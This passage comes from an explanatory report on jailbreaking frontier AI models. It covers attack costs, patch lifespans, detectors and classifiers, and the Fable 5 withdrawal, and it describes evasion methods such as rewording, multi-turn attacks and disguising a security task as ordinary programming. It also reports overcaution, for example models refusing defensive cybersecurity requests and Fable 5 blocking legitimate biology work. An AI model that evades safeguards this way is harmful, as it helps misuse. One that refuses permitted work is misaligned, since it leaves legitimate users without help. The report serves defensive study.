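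The announcement also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. The technical report contradicts this. No combination was universal in biology on Grok 4.5, and most of those found by random search worked in only one domain.

### What "more than $14,200" means

When the researchers found no working jailbreak, they could still set a lower limit on the cost of finding one, as with an unclaimed prize. If 1,000 candidate jailbreaks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 similar candidates would work. An attacker would then have to try at least about 333 on average, and the lower limit is the cost of trying that many.

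The limit therefore depends on how much the researchers tested. If they had tried twice as many candidates and still found nothing, it would have doubled to about $28,400, and with a tenth as many it would have been $1,420, even though the model would have been equally secure.

The report says that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this amount, but that minimum applies to average spending, and some attackers will spend less. If three candidates in 1,000 work, an attacker who tests 100 has about a 26% chance of finding one, at a cost of roughly $4,300.

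The $14,200 figure also seems inconsistent with the formula. On a model where almost nothing passes the screen, an attacker who screens makes about eight attempts per candidate and one who doesn't makes 103, so their limits should differ by a factor of about 13. But the report gives $14,200 for both attackers and for all four models, even though the formula uses each model's own price. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who doesn't screen, the limit for the one who does would be nearer $1,100. The figure is safer to read as a common ceiling on the scale than as an estimate for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

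A better attack could cost less than any of these limits. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many candidates would have been too expensive, though they acknowledge these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

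A few extra turns of conversation can make an attack more likely to succeed. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% with a single message to 11.16% over several turns, and the rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. The rate fell for all three Amazon models tested.

An attacker might also save money by choosing a lower reasoning setting. Timm and colleagues mostly ran the models at high levels of reasoning, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak. Cisco found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on. FAR.AI's dollar figures may therefore be too high where a provider lets users turn reasoning down.

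Other omissions make the figures too low, especially for beginners. The figures include the provider's charges for using the model, but not the time FAR.AI's staff spent collecting and rewriting 67 techniques, building a grader and choosing combinations. On Grok 4.5, the expert needed about 1.3 candidates per universal jailbreak, compared with 16 for random search. The table leaves out the value of the expert's knowledge, which is most of the cost of choosing candidates this way.

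The formula also leaves out account bans, which are likely when someone sends thousands of requests about nerve agents and bombs. Bans would probably add most to the cost of attacking the best-defended models, where an attacker has to try many more candidates. Clymer and colleagues suggest adding the time needed to regain access, which would work here too, but FAR.AI would need to know how quickly each provider bans people.

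### Are jailbroken answers worse?

Neither the seven-hour figure nor the dollar costs show that an attacker would get correct instructions. The UK AI Security Institute notes that its comparison of the two models measured how far they complied, not whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific and relevant but didn't check that they were correct.

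In their 2025 paper *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues named the loss of ability that a jailbreak can cause. Cunningham and colleagues also saw this loss when they disguised science questions. If every jailbreak reduced a model's ability as much as the more damaging of their two disguises, a safeguard would give some protection even after someone bypassed it.

More recent work suggests that the strongest models lose little capability when jailbroken. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, as finding that this loss disappears as models become more capable. They conclude that nobody should rely on it for safety. The institute also found that the answers it obtained with universal jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

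These results can be consistent, because the tax depends on the jailbreak as well as the model. With a heavily disguised request, the model has to work out what the user is asking and then answer it, and a stronger model can probably do both more easily. The institute's testers were also looking for jailbreaks that preserved accuracy. A competent attacker would do the same, so the accuracy lost with the best available jailbreak matters more than the average loss across many.

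The jailbreak tax may last longest where safeguards are strongest. If a classifier blocks every lightly disguised request, attackers must use heavy disguises, which are most likely to confuse the model. A fair test would compare the model's accuracy under the jailbreaks that still work on a well-defended system. FAR.AI could not do this for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol because it found no working jailbreaks for either. In future versions of the leaderboard, it plans to measure more of what jailbroken models can do.

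Even a small loss of accuracy could matter in a long project. In a hypothetical example, a model without safeguards gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and all 20 right 67% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the rate for each step to 95%, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. A trained chemist might notice a bad step and ask again, but a novice would probably carry on.

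## How long patches last

A jailbreak that costs $300 to find is a better deal if it works for a year than if the provider blocks it the next day. Three delays determine how much use attackers get. The detection time runs from a jailbreak's first use until the provider notices it. The patch time runs from then until the provider deploys a fix, and the two together make up the jailbreak's lifespan. The return time runs from the fix until somebody has a working variant.

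These delays don't matter equally. Suppose a provider takes 20 days to notice a jailbreak and one day to patch it, and attackers need seven days to produce a working variant. They then have a working jailbreak for 21 days in every 28, or 75% of the time. Patching instantly would lower that only to 74%. Noticing in ten days would lower it to 61%, and a fix so thorough that the next variant took 14 days would lower it to 60%. (All these figures are invented.)

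No AI company regularly publishes detection times, patch times or return times for jailbreaks, though companies have disclosed a few patch times. Detection times are almost entirely unknown, since finding out when somebody first used a jailbreak requires the provider's logs. There is more evidence about return times, because outside researchers can alter an old jailbreak and try it again.

### Patch times that companies have disclosed

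The fastest disclosed fix took one business day. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it closed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent found by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. It combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking of the agent, so it was not a jailbreak in the usual sense. A jailbreak exploits a learned tendency, which programmers can't correct the way they correct faulty code because it isn't located in any one line.

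For jailbreaks, the published dates give only upper limits on how long fixes took. Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that before launch the company dealt with everything they found. No fix can have taken more than 36 days, though some may have taken hours. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the government's order, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Both companies had strong reasons to hurry, because OpenAI was about to release a model and Anthropic had suspended access to one. Fixes may take longer when a company isn't under such pressure.

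Some reports get no substantive reply. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article on disclosure, emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. When the article appeared in August 2026, xAI had sent only an automated response. The company may have patched the jailbreak without saying so, but outsiders can't easily check.

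Company rules help explain why there is no public record. The non-disclosure terms of Anthropic's weapons bounty cover even resolved jailbreaks. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers that let anyone look up a known software flaw. Yet a running record is feasible, since Anthropic keeps one for flaws that Claude has helped it find in other people's open-source software. By 2 November 2026, that record listed 5,087 disclosed flaws, 629 of them with known patches. A similar list for jailbreaks could give dates and severity without describing any method.

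Companies also disagree about how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. Google argues that they need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", while Barton-Cooper and his co-author, Adam Gleave, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The two sides may be thinking of different safeguards, since retraining a large model takes far longer than retraining a classifier. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for both cases by letting staff raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental ability of the model and would take a long time to patch.

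Detection can start before a jailbreak works. Towards the end of the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards, testers set off many warnings while developing each universal attack. OpenAI had turned off account bans for them, but an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing the attack. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak sets off far fewer warnings, so detection works better against people who develop jailbreaks than against those who copy them.

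### What an update did to the jailbreaks of 2023

Shen and colleagues also ran their 55 popular and 129 less popular jailbreaks on two later versions of GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of forbidden questions each version answered.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Popular texts, average | Popular texts, best | Less popular texts, average | Less popular texts, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
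| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June version of the model was almost as easy to jailbreak as the March version, although "Do Anything Now" had been on Reddit since January. On the November version, 39 of the 55 popular jailbreak texts (71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time.

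By then, the model was about a quarter as likely to answer a question when a popular jailbreak was added to it. It even refused to work out 1 + 1 when the sum came with one of the blocked jailbreaks. The jailbreak's text must have triggered the refusal, because the sum was harmless. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks.

A safeguard of this kind is vulnerable to rewording. When the researchers automatically altered 1%, 5% and 10% of the words, the success rate of the most effective jailbreak rose from 47.7% to 51.7%, 77.8% and 85.7% respectively, though the most effective jailbreak may have been a different one each time. For these jailbreaks, the researchers needed fewer than four rewordings on average to beat the original score.

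The average text recovered much less. Depending on the rewording method, the average rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, still below the 41.6% for asking without a jailbreak. Altering 10% of the words gave a lower average than altering 5%, presumably because heavier changes spoiled the weaker jailbreaks. The update therefore still worked against someone who reworded a popular text picked at random, but not against a determined attacker, who would try several and keep the best.

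It also missed some jailbreaks. Three of the 129 less popular texts still worked more than 80% of the time without any rewording. If the sample was typical, about 2% of the less popular jailbreaks kept most of their effectiveness.

An update also protects only people who use the updated version. The 55 texts included the latest one from each large family, and some of those dated from December 2023. The researchers tested them on the March version, so OpenAI must still have been offering it to developers about nine months after its release. An attacker with the same access could have avoided the November safeguard by choosing the older version.

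### What the 240-day figure measures

Shen and colleagues' best-known finding is that five jailbreaks succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the earliest of them had stayed online for more than 240 days. The researchers took the 240 days from the dates of posts and the 95% from tests on model versions fixed in March 2023, so they did not measure whether the earliest jailbreak kept working for those eight months. A fixed version doesn't change when the provider improves its safeguards, so a text that works on it in March should work just as well in December.

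The comparison of three versions is the closest substitute for a measured lifespan. The best of the 55 popular texts was still nearly perfect on the June version, but none scored above 47.7% on the November version. All five jailbreaks were among those texts, so each had lost at least half its effect by November.

Some popular jailbreaks may therefore have worked for most of 2023 for developers who used the dated versions. On the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI could change the safeguards at any time, they may have stopped working much sooner. The last recorded variant of the original "Do Anything Now" text dates from 11 October, almost four weeks before the November version came out. Shen and colleagues suggest that people gave up on it because companies kept patching.

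Jailbreak lifespans have probably become shorter since then, if cybercrime forum users were right when they complained to each other that jailbreaks lasted a week at most.

### A detector that trains itself

The jailbreaks in circulation change even when nobody has patched anything, so a safeguard built to recognise older ones gradually becomes less useful. Piet and colleagues trained an input classifier to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of a dataset that ran from February to December 2023 and contained about 3,900 jailbreaks along with harmless WildChat prompts. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

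Paying people to label every new prompt would solve this but cost too much. The researchers used self-training instead:

1. People label the prompts from the first month as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers train the detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives during the following week.
3. The researchers add those prompts to the training data and treat the detector's labels as correct.
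4. They retrain the detector on the larger collection, use it for the next week and repeat from step 2.

A detector can learn from its own labels when jailbreaks change gradually. Suppose this week's new variant keeps most of an old jailbreak and adds a few phrases. The detector recognises the old part and labels the whole prompt as a jailbreak, and retraining then teaches it the new phrases. Next week it can recognise a variant that keeps only those phrases. But if it misses a variant, the prompt goes into the training data as harmless, and retraining makes the mistake harder to correct.

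With the detector set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, weekly self-training kept the miss rate at 0.3% over the whole period, compared with an average of 4.2% for the unchanged detector. Having people label every prompt gave no further improvement. In the last month of data, retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly.

Self-training depends heavily on the initial human labels. When people labelled only the first week, the self-trained detector could not get its false refusal rate down to 0.1%. At a false refusal rate of 1%, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 2.0% for a detector without retraining. Self-training clearly didn't help in this case, but the gap is too small to be sure that it did harm.

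These results also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. Nobody had deployed it in 2023, and the people writing jailbreaks were trying to get past ChatGPT, so the rise to 5.5% happened without anyone trying to beat the detector. In real use, attackers would notice which texts it blocked and try something different. Jailbreaks would then change less gradually, and self-training relies on gradual change.

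The data were also easier than real traffic in one respect, because they contained relatively few new texts that a detector might miss. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were drawn at random from only 76 texts on JailbreakChat, each paired with a different harmful request, so the average text appeared about 40 times. Some repetition is realistic because real users also copy popular texts, but a detector that has learned to recognise a text can easily catch it again.

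Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack missing from its training data. Among prompts that had obtained harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. They built a second system for such cases, called active monitoring. It takes prompts that have already produced a harmful answer, separates the reusable text from the request, and tries that text with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

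Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the same automated attacks, because it tests what a text does instead of how it reads. It missed more ordinary jailbreaks than the self-trained detector. It acts only after the model has given a harmful answer, so it can't prevent the first use, but it could shorten the detection time, and analysts could add the attacks it finds to the detector's training data.

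### Patching from a single example

A provider that has noticed a jailbreak may have only one example to work from. In 2024, Peng and colleagues tested how much a defence could learn from one successful example of each of six kinds of attack. They had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests, then trained an input classifier on the imitations along with harmless prompts.

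The classifier cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions kept out of the training data more than 15-fold. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. The average success rate was 12% when the classifier learned only from the original examples, repeated many times, and about 1.3% when it learned from the full set of imitations. The researchers set the threshold to preserve the original system's refusal rate, so the improvement didn't come simply from blocking more requests of every kind.

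Even after a 15-fold reduction, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed. Suppose every altered version worked before the patch and one in 15 works after it. If each attempt is independent, an attacker has about a 50% chance of finding one that works within ten tries. The researchers also didn't adapt the altered versions to the patched classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design new attacks to get around it.

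Peng and colleagues write that rapid response makes sense only if the provider can notice new jailbreaks and update the classifier quickly, and if the failures before the patch do little damage. Their experiment simply assumed that the provider could notice jailbreaks quickly by checking answers afterwards. Rapid response therefore suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because a patch can arrive partway through, but it is a poor main defence where a single answer could cause serious harm. The provider may also get a warning if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as swearing, before they use it for anything dangerous.

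### Recent systems, tested again after each fix

For recent models, the best evidence on how quickly jailbreaks return comes from testers who try again after each patch. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response to each round's findings. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours, and these appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

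A skilled team with good access could therefore find a way around a patch within hours. The testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it applied, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Attackers have none of this access and would presumably need longer, but nobody seems to have measured how much longer.

OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, almost the same as without it, so the jailbreak did not make the model worse at hacking. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after further fixes, 0%. The fixes worked well against this jailbreak, but OpenAI reports the final figure for that attack alone, so the result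 doesn't show how much the jailbreak would have to change to work again.

A company can also announce a patch without outside confirmation that it works. The institute found a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, after six hours of work. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder.

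Patching seems to have achieved more in biology. Between May and August 2025, the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on the biology safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the two teams met about once a week. The fixes included software changes, changes to policy enforcement, and retrained classifiers. By the end, the institute judged the system substantially stronger. It still found universal attacks, but they required sophisticated techniques and had become harder to develop without setting off warnings.

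This may reflect the subject more than the quality of the patches, since hacking has more legitimate uses and is harder to block broadly. The two sets of tests also took place a year apart.

Replacing the model doesn't reliably remove old weaknesses either, as Timm and colleagues found when they compared two versions of Grok.

### Why a patch misses the next wording

A jailbreak combines a mechanism, such as giving the model a role to play, with wording that carries it out. The same mechanism can be worded in an enormous number of ways, which Timm and colleagues relied on when they rewrote public techniques for their tests. A patch that recognises only the wording leaves the mechanism available to anyone who can rephrase the prompt.

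One defence that Peng and colleagues tested used a language model to write rules that block any prompt containing certain text patterns. After a single example, the rules cut the success of the same kinds of attack more than 15-fold. But they lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the retrained classifier did. A rule only blocks prompts that match its pattern, while a classifier trained on hundreds of varied examples can learn what they have in common.

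Training on generated examples of a jailbreak only helps against variants that resemble them. Anthropic reports that government testers built an automated system that modified a fairly ineffective jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one. A provider that trains only on imitations of the original might not be protected against the final version. Ignoring a jailbreak because it rarely works would also be a mistake, since somebody may be able to improve it.

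A broader fix can target something the attacker can't easily change. A useful answer to a request for a nerve agent recipe has to contain the recipe, however the request is worded. A classifier that reads the answer can catch it even if the jailbreak is new. Attackers respond by getting the model to disguise the answer too, which is one reason for the classifier to read the request as well. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture after government testers found one especially serious universal jailbreak, because it judged that a patch would not be enough. Changes of this size take longer than retraining a classifier, but they can remove a weakness that many variants share.

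Timm and colleagues recommend separate checks on the user's input, the model's reasoning, its output and its internal activations. The benefit depends on whether the checks fail independently. If a new variant has a 10% chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has a 0.1% chance of passing all three. If the provider trained all three on the same examples, they may miss the same variants, and the chance could be close to 10%. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

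To find out whether a fix covers the whole class of attacks, a provider has to test it on variants left out of the training data and let testers adapt to the patched system. It also has to check what else the fix blocks, because a classifier that covers more variants is likely to block more harmless requests too. The new classifier for Fable 5 stopped nearly every use of one reported technique, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also interrupted routine coding and debugging more often.

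## What defence costs the provider and its users

Safeguards can interrupt users' work, such as a coding session. The provider has to pay for the computing that classifiers use and for staff and outside testers, and it may lose customers to more permissive rivals. The computing cost grows with every exchange, while a round of testing costs about the same however many people use the model.

### From 23.7% more computing to almost none

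Anthropic's first classifiers were expensive to run. Sharma and colleagues measured a version meant for everyday use, which was far less strict than the prototype in the first bounty. The everyday version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, so a hypothetical company that spent $1 billion a year running its models would have paid another $237 million. It also raised the share of Claude.ai traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers.

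The 2026 design needed over 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring exchanges without blocking them, and it flagged 0.05% of them.

| System | Computing (older system = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.073% |
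| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier was the most expensive of the four, so comparing the final system with it makes the saving look larger. The final system cuts the older system's overhead about 29-fold. If that overhead was close to the original 23.7%, the final system adds less than 1%, or about $8 million on that billion-dollar bill.

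The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is harder to interpret because the two figures come from very different classifiers. The 0.38% is for a system Anthropic trained to block information about chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and on that comparison the redesign cut refusals by about a third. The final system also refuses more than the two-stage system did, which suggests that some of the saving in computing came from a change that led to more refusals for users.

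### How a cheap first screen saves money

In the two-stage system, a small model screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a full classifier that costs about three times as much to run.

Suppose the screen costs one unit per exchange and the full classifier costs three. If the screen sends 10 of every 100 exchanges to the full classifier, the screen costs 100 units and the full classifier costs 30, for a total of 130. Running the full classifier on all 100 exchanges would cost 300 units, or 2.3 times as much. The screen accounts for 100 of the 130 units, or 77%, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

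Many false alarms from the screen are tolerable, because each one leads only to a second check that the user never notices. Misses are more serious, because an attack that the screen lets through never reaches the full classifier. The researchers therefore set the screen's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

Most of the money was going on the screen, so the next step was to replace it with a probe, which reuses numbers the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one of Google's open-weight models needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate model. Their own probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. If the probe is free and each exchange it passes on costs 3 units, 100 exchanges cost 5.5 × 3 = 16.5 units. That is about an eighth of the earlier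 130, consistent with the roughly eightfold saving the researchers found.

The two-stage system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from screening. A newer full classifier with more efficient software would have cut the cost threefold on its own. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Why most blocked exchanges are harmless

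Even at a very low refusal rate, most refusals are mistakes if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a provider handles 100 million exchanges a day, 1,000 of them are real attempts to get help with weapons, and the classifier catches 95% of those attempts. The table applies both published refusal rates to that traffic.

| | 0.38% refused | 0.05% refused |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges blocked per day | 380,000 | 50,000 |
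| Real attacks among them | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless exchanges among them | 379,050 | 49,050 |
| Harmless share of blocks | 99.75% | 98.1% |

The better system still blocks about 52 harmless exchanges for every attack it stops, compared with 399 for the earlier one. It now blocks about one in 2,000 harmless exchanges. For half of its blocks to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

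The figure of 1,000 attacks a day is a guess. If there were 10,000, the harmless share at the lower refusal rate would fall to 81%. In an earlier study, jailbreaks made up about 0.27% of the WildChat prompts. The same rate here would mean 270,000 jailbreaks a day, but presumably few of the WildChat jailbreaks were about weapons.

A single block is therefore poor grounds for closing an account. Reviewing every block by hand would also be expensive. At one minute each, 50,000 blocks would take about 104 people an eight-hour day, and 380,000 would take nearly 800 people. Repeated blocks are better evidence because someone developing a jailbreak tends to trigger many of them, but a virologist doing legitimate work tends to as well.

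### Who gets refused

False refusals fall mainly on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. If all of the blocked 0.05% of traffic came from the 1% about biology or security, one in 20 of those exchanges would be blocked.

Borges, Price and Levinson (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 real examples from a US college competition in which students defend computer networks. Leading models refused defensive requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing its weak points before an attack) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware.

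Telling the model that the user had permission to do the work made refusals more common. That is frustrating for an honest defender, but an attacker can make the same claim, so a model that complied because of it would be very easy to jailbreak.

Classifiers for the strongest models have caused more complaints. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered blocked requests instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That rate isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each exchange has an independent 0.1% chance of a block, a session of 50 exchanges has a 4.9% chance of at least one.

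Benchmark scores give some idea of what users lose. Claude Mythos is a restricted release of the same model as Fable, with looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of less than one point between the newer pair. Some users lose more than these averages show. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

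Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers several times. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. In September, Fable 5.1 reduced cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by about 60%. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports a further drop in November of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If these figures are comparable, cybersecurity blocks have fallen by about 84% in total and biology blocks by about 91%, but these totals are rough because the figures come from different sets of products.

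Part of the September drop in blocks came from a change in the rules, not from a more accurate classifier. Anthropic began to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Anthropic says the November safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. Even after the September changes, it expected Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards to trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

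### Staff, testers and lost customers

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. Anthropic says its staff, two governments and several private organisations also spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. It later announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

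Testing costs little compared with the computing for the first classifiers. At an illustrative $100 an hour, 5,000 hours of testing would cost $500,000. The 700,000 hours of GPU time that OpenAI spent searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Skilled people may be harder to find than the money, and each engineer who moves to safeguards leaves other work undone.

Defence can also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic required business users of Fable 5 to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. After feedback from customers, it worked with more than 100 of them to develop a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage.

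No provider seems to have published how many customers it has lost because of its safeguards, and the other evidence is thin. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. This is only one person's account, and such a company benefits when customers use several providers. But Anthropic listed safeguards alongside price and data retention when it described what customers had asked it to improve, so it evidently saw a commercial problem.

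### Looser safeguards for vetted users

A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang can send the same request. Trusted-access schemes therefore check the user's identity and purpose, and loosen the safeguards for those who pass. Suppose that among people who ask for exploit code, one in 100 members of the public is a criminal, compared with one in 10,000 vetted users. Refusing 10,000 people would stop 100 criminals in the public group but only one in the vetted group.

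OpenAI runs such a scheme for cybersecurity, called Daybreak, which has two levels. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that carry out authorised attacks on systems to test them. Blue reduces refusals on several older models, but only Red reduces them on GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither level removes every safeguard.

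Accounts with looser access are more valuable to a thief than ordinary ones. When OpenAI gave vetted defenders looser access to GPT-5.5, it required phishing-resistant login protection and continued to block malicious work such as credential theft. Daybreak's looser settings stay off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects, and customers may not pass their access on to anyone else.

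Anthropic has separate programmes for security and the life sciences, and biologists had to wait longer for access to stronger models. In August 2026, Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme, and other biology and chemistry researchers could use nothing stronger than its Opus models. By November, vetted organisations in both fields could apply for Mythos 5.2.

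Vetting favours people with an established employer. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Daybreak Red, and Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to US organisations. An independent researcher may have equally good reasons to want access but nobody to vouch for them. Anthropic offers some customers a partial alternative. According to Pogorelec, enterprise customers outside the security programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a narrow product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

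### Why only a few subjects get strong protection

Each additional subject that a provider's safeguards cover leads to more false refusals. If 20 separate classifiers each wrongly blocked a different 0.05% of traffic, together they would block 1%, or a million exchanges a day in the earlier example. Providers therefore reserve the strictest safeguards for misuse that could do enormous damage.

A rough calculation shows why severity matters so much. Suppose a false refusal costs a user $1 in lost time. If the misuse would cause $10 million of damage, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above one in 10 million. If it would cause $1,000 of damage, the chance has to be above one in 1,000. (These figures are invented, and they assume that a refusal actually prevents the damage.)

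This kind of defence also suits weapons because a novice needs help with many steps, so a classifier can still stop the project even if it occasionally lets an answer through. An attacker who wants a fraudulent email may need only one answer.

But even in biology, harmless and dangerous work overlap. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Anthropic blocked almost all biology when it launched Fable 5, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This let everyone else use the model sooner, but most of the burden fell on biologists.

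In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests by how much they would help attackers compared with defenders. It blocks ransomware outright. It also blocks penetration testing and exploit development, both routine professional work, until it can better identify trustworthy users. It tries to allow most searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could find, since attackers could use those models instead and a refusal would mainly hinder defenders. It still blocks many low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

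The range of requests that classifiers block can also grow as models improve. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic widened that set for Fable 5 partly because the underlying model could now do useful laboratory design work, such as predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The same ability could help someone design a gene therapy or a dangerous virus. A more capable model can therefore lead to more false refusals even if its classifier is as accurate as the previous one.

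## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the disclosure of jailbreaks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strict classifiers on Tuesday 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but had withdrawn both by Friday night.

### Four days in June

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its motive is unclear. It told Axios only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

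Accounts of Friday differ. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat.

The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both. Its other models stayed available.

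According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no specific reason, so the company had to infer that a reported jailbreak was behind it. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, blamed a different jailbreak, posted on X by the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator. SecurityWeek reports that Pliny claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 on subjects such as chemistry and explosives, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. The evidence that Amazon's report was the cause is much stronger, because both Anthropic and Axios' sources point to it.

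### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. Anthropic had shown her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

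The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the job as ordinary programming work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

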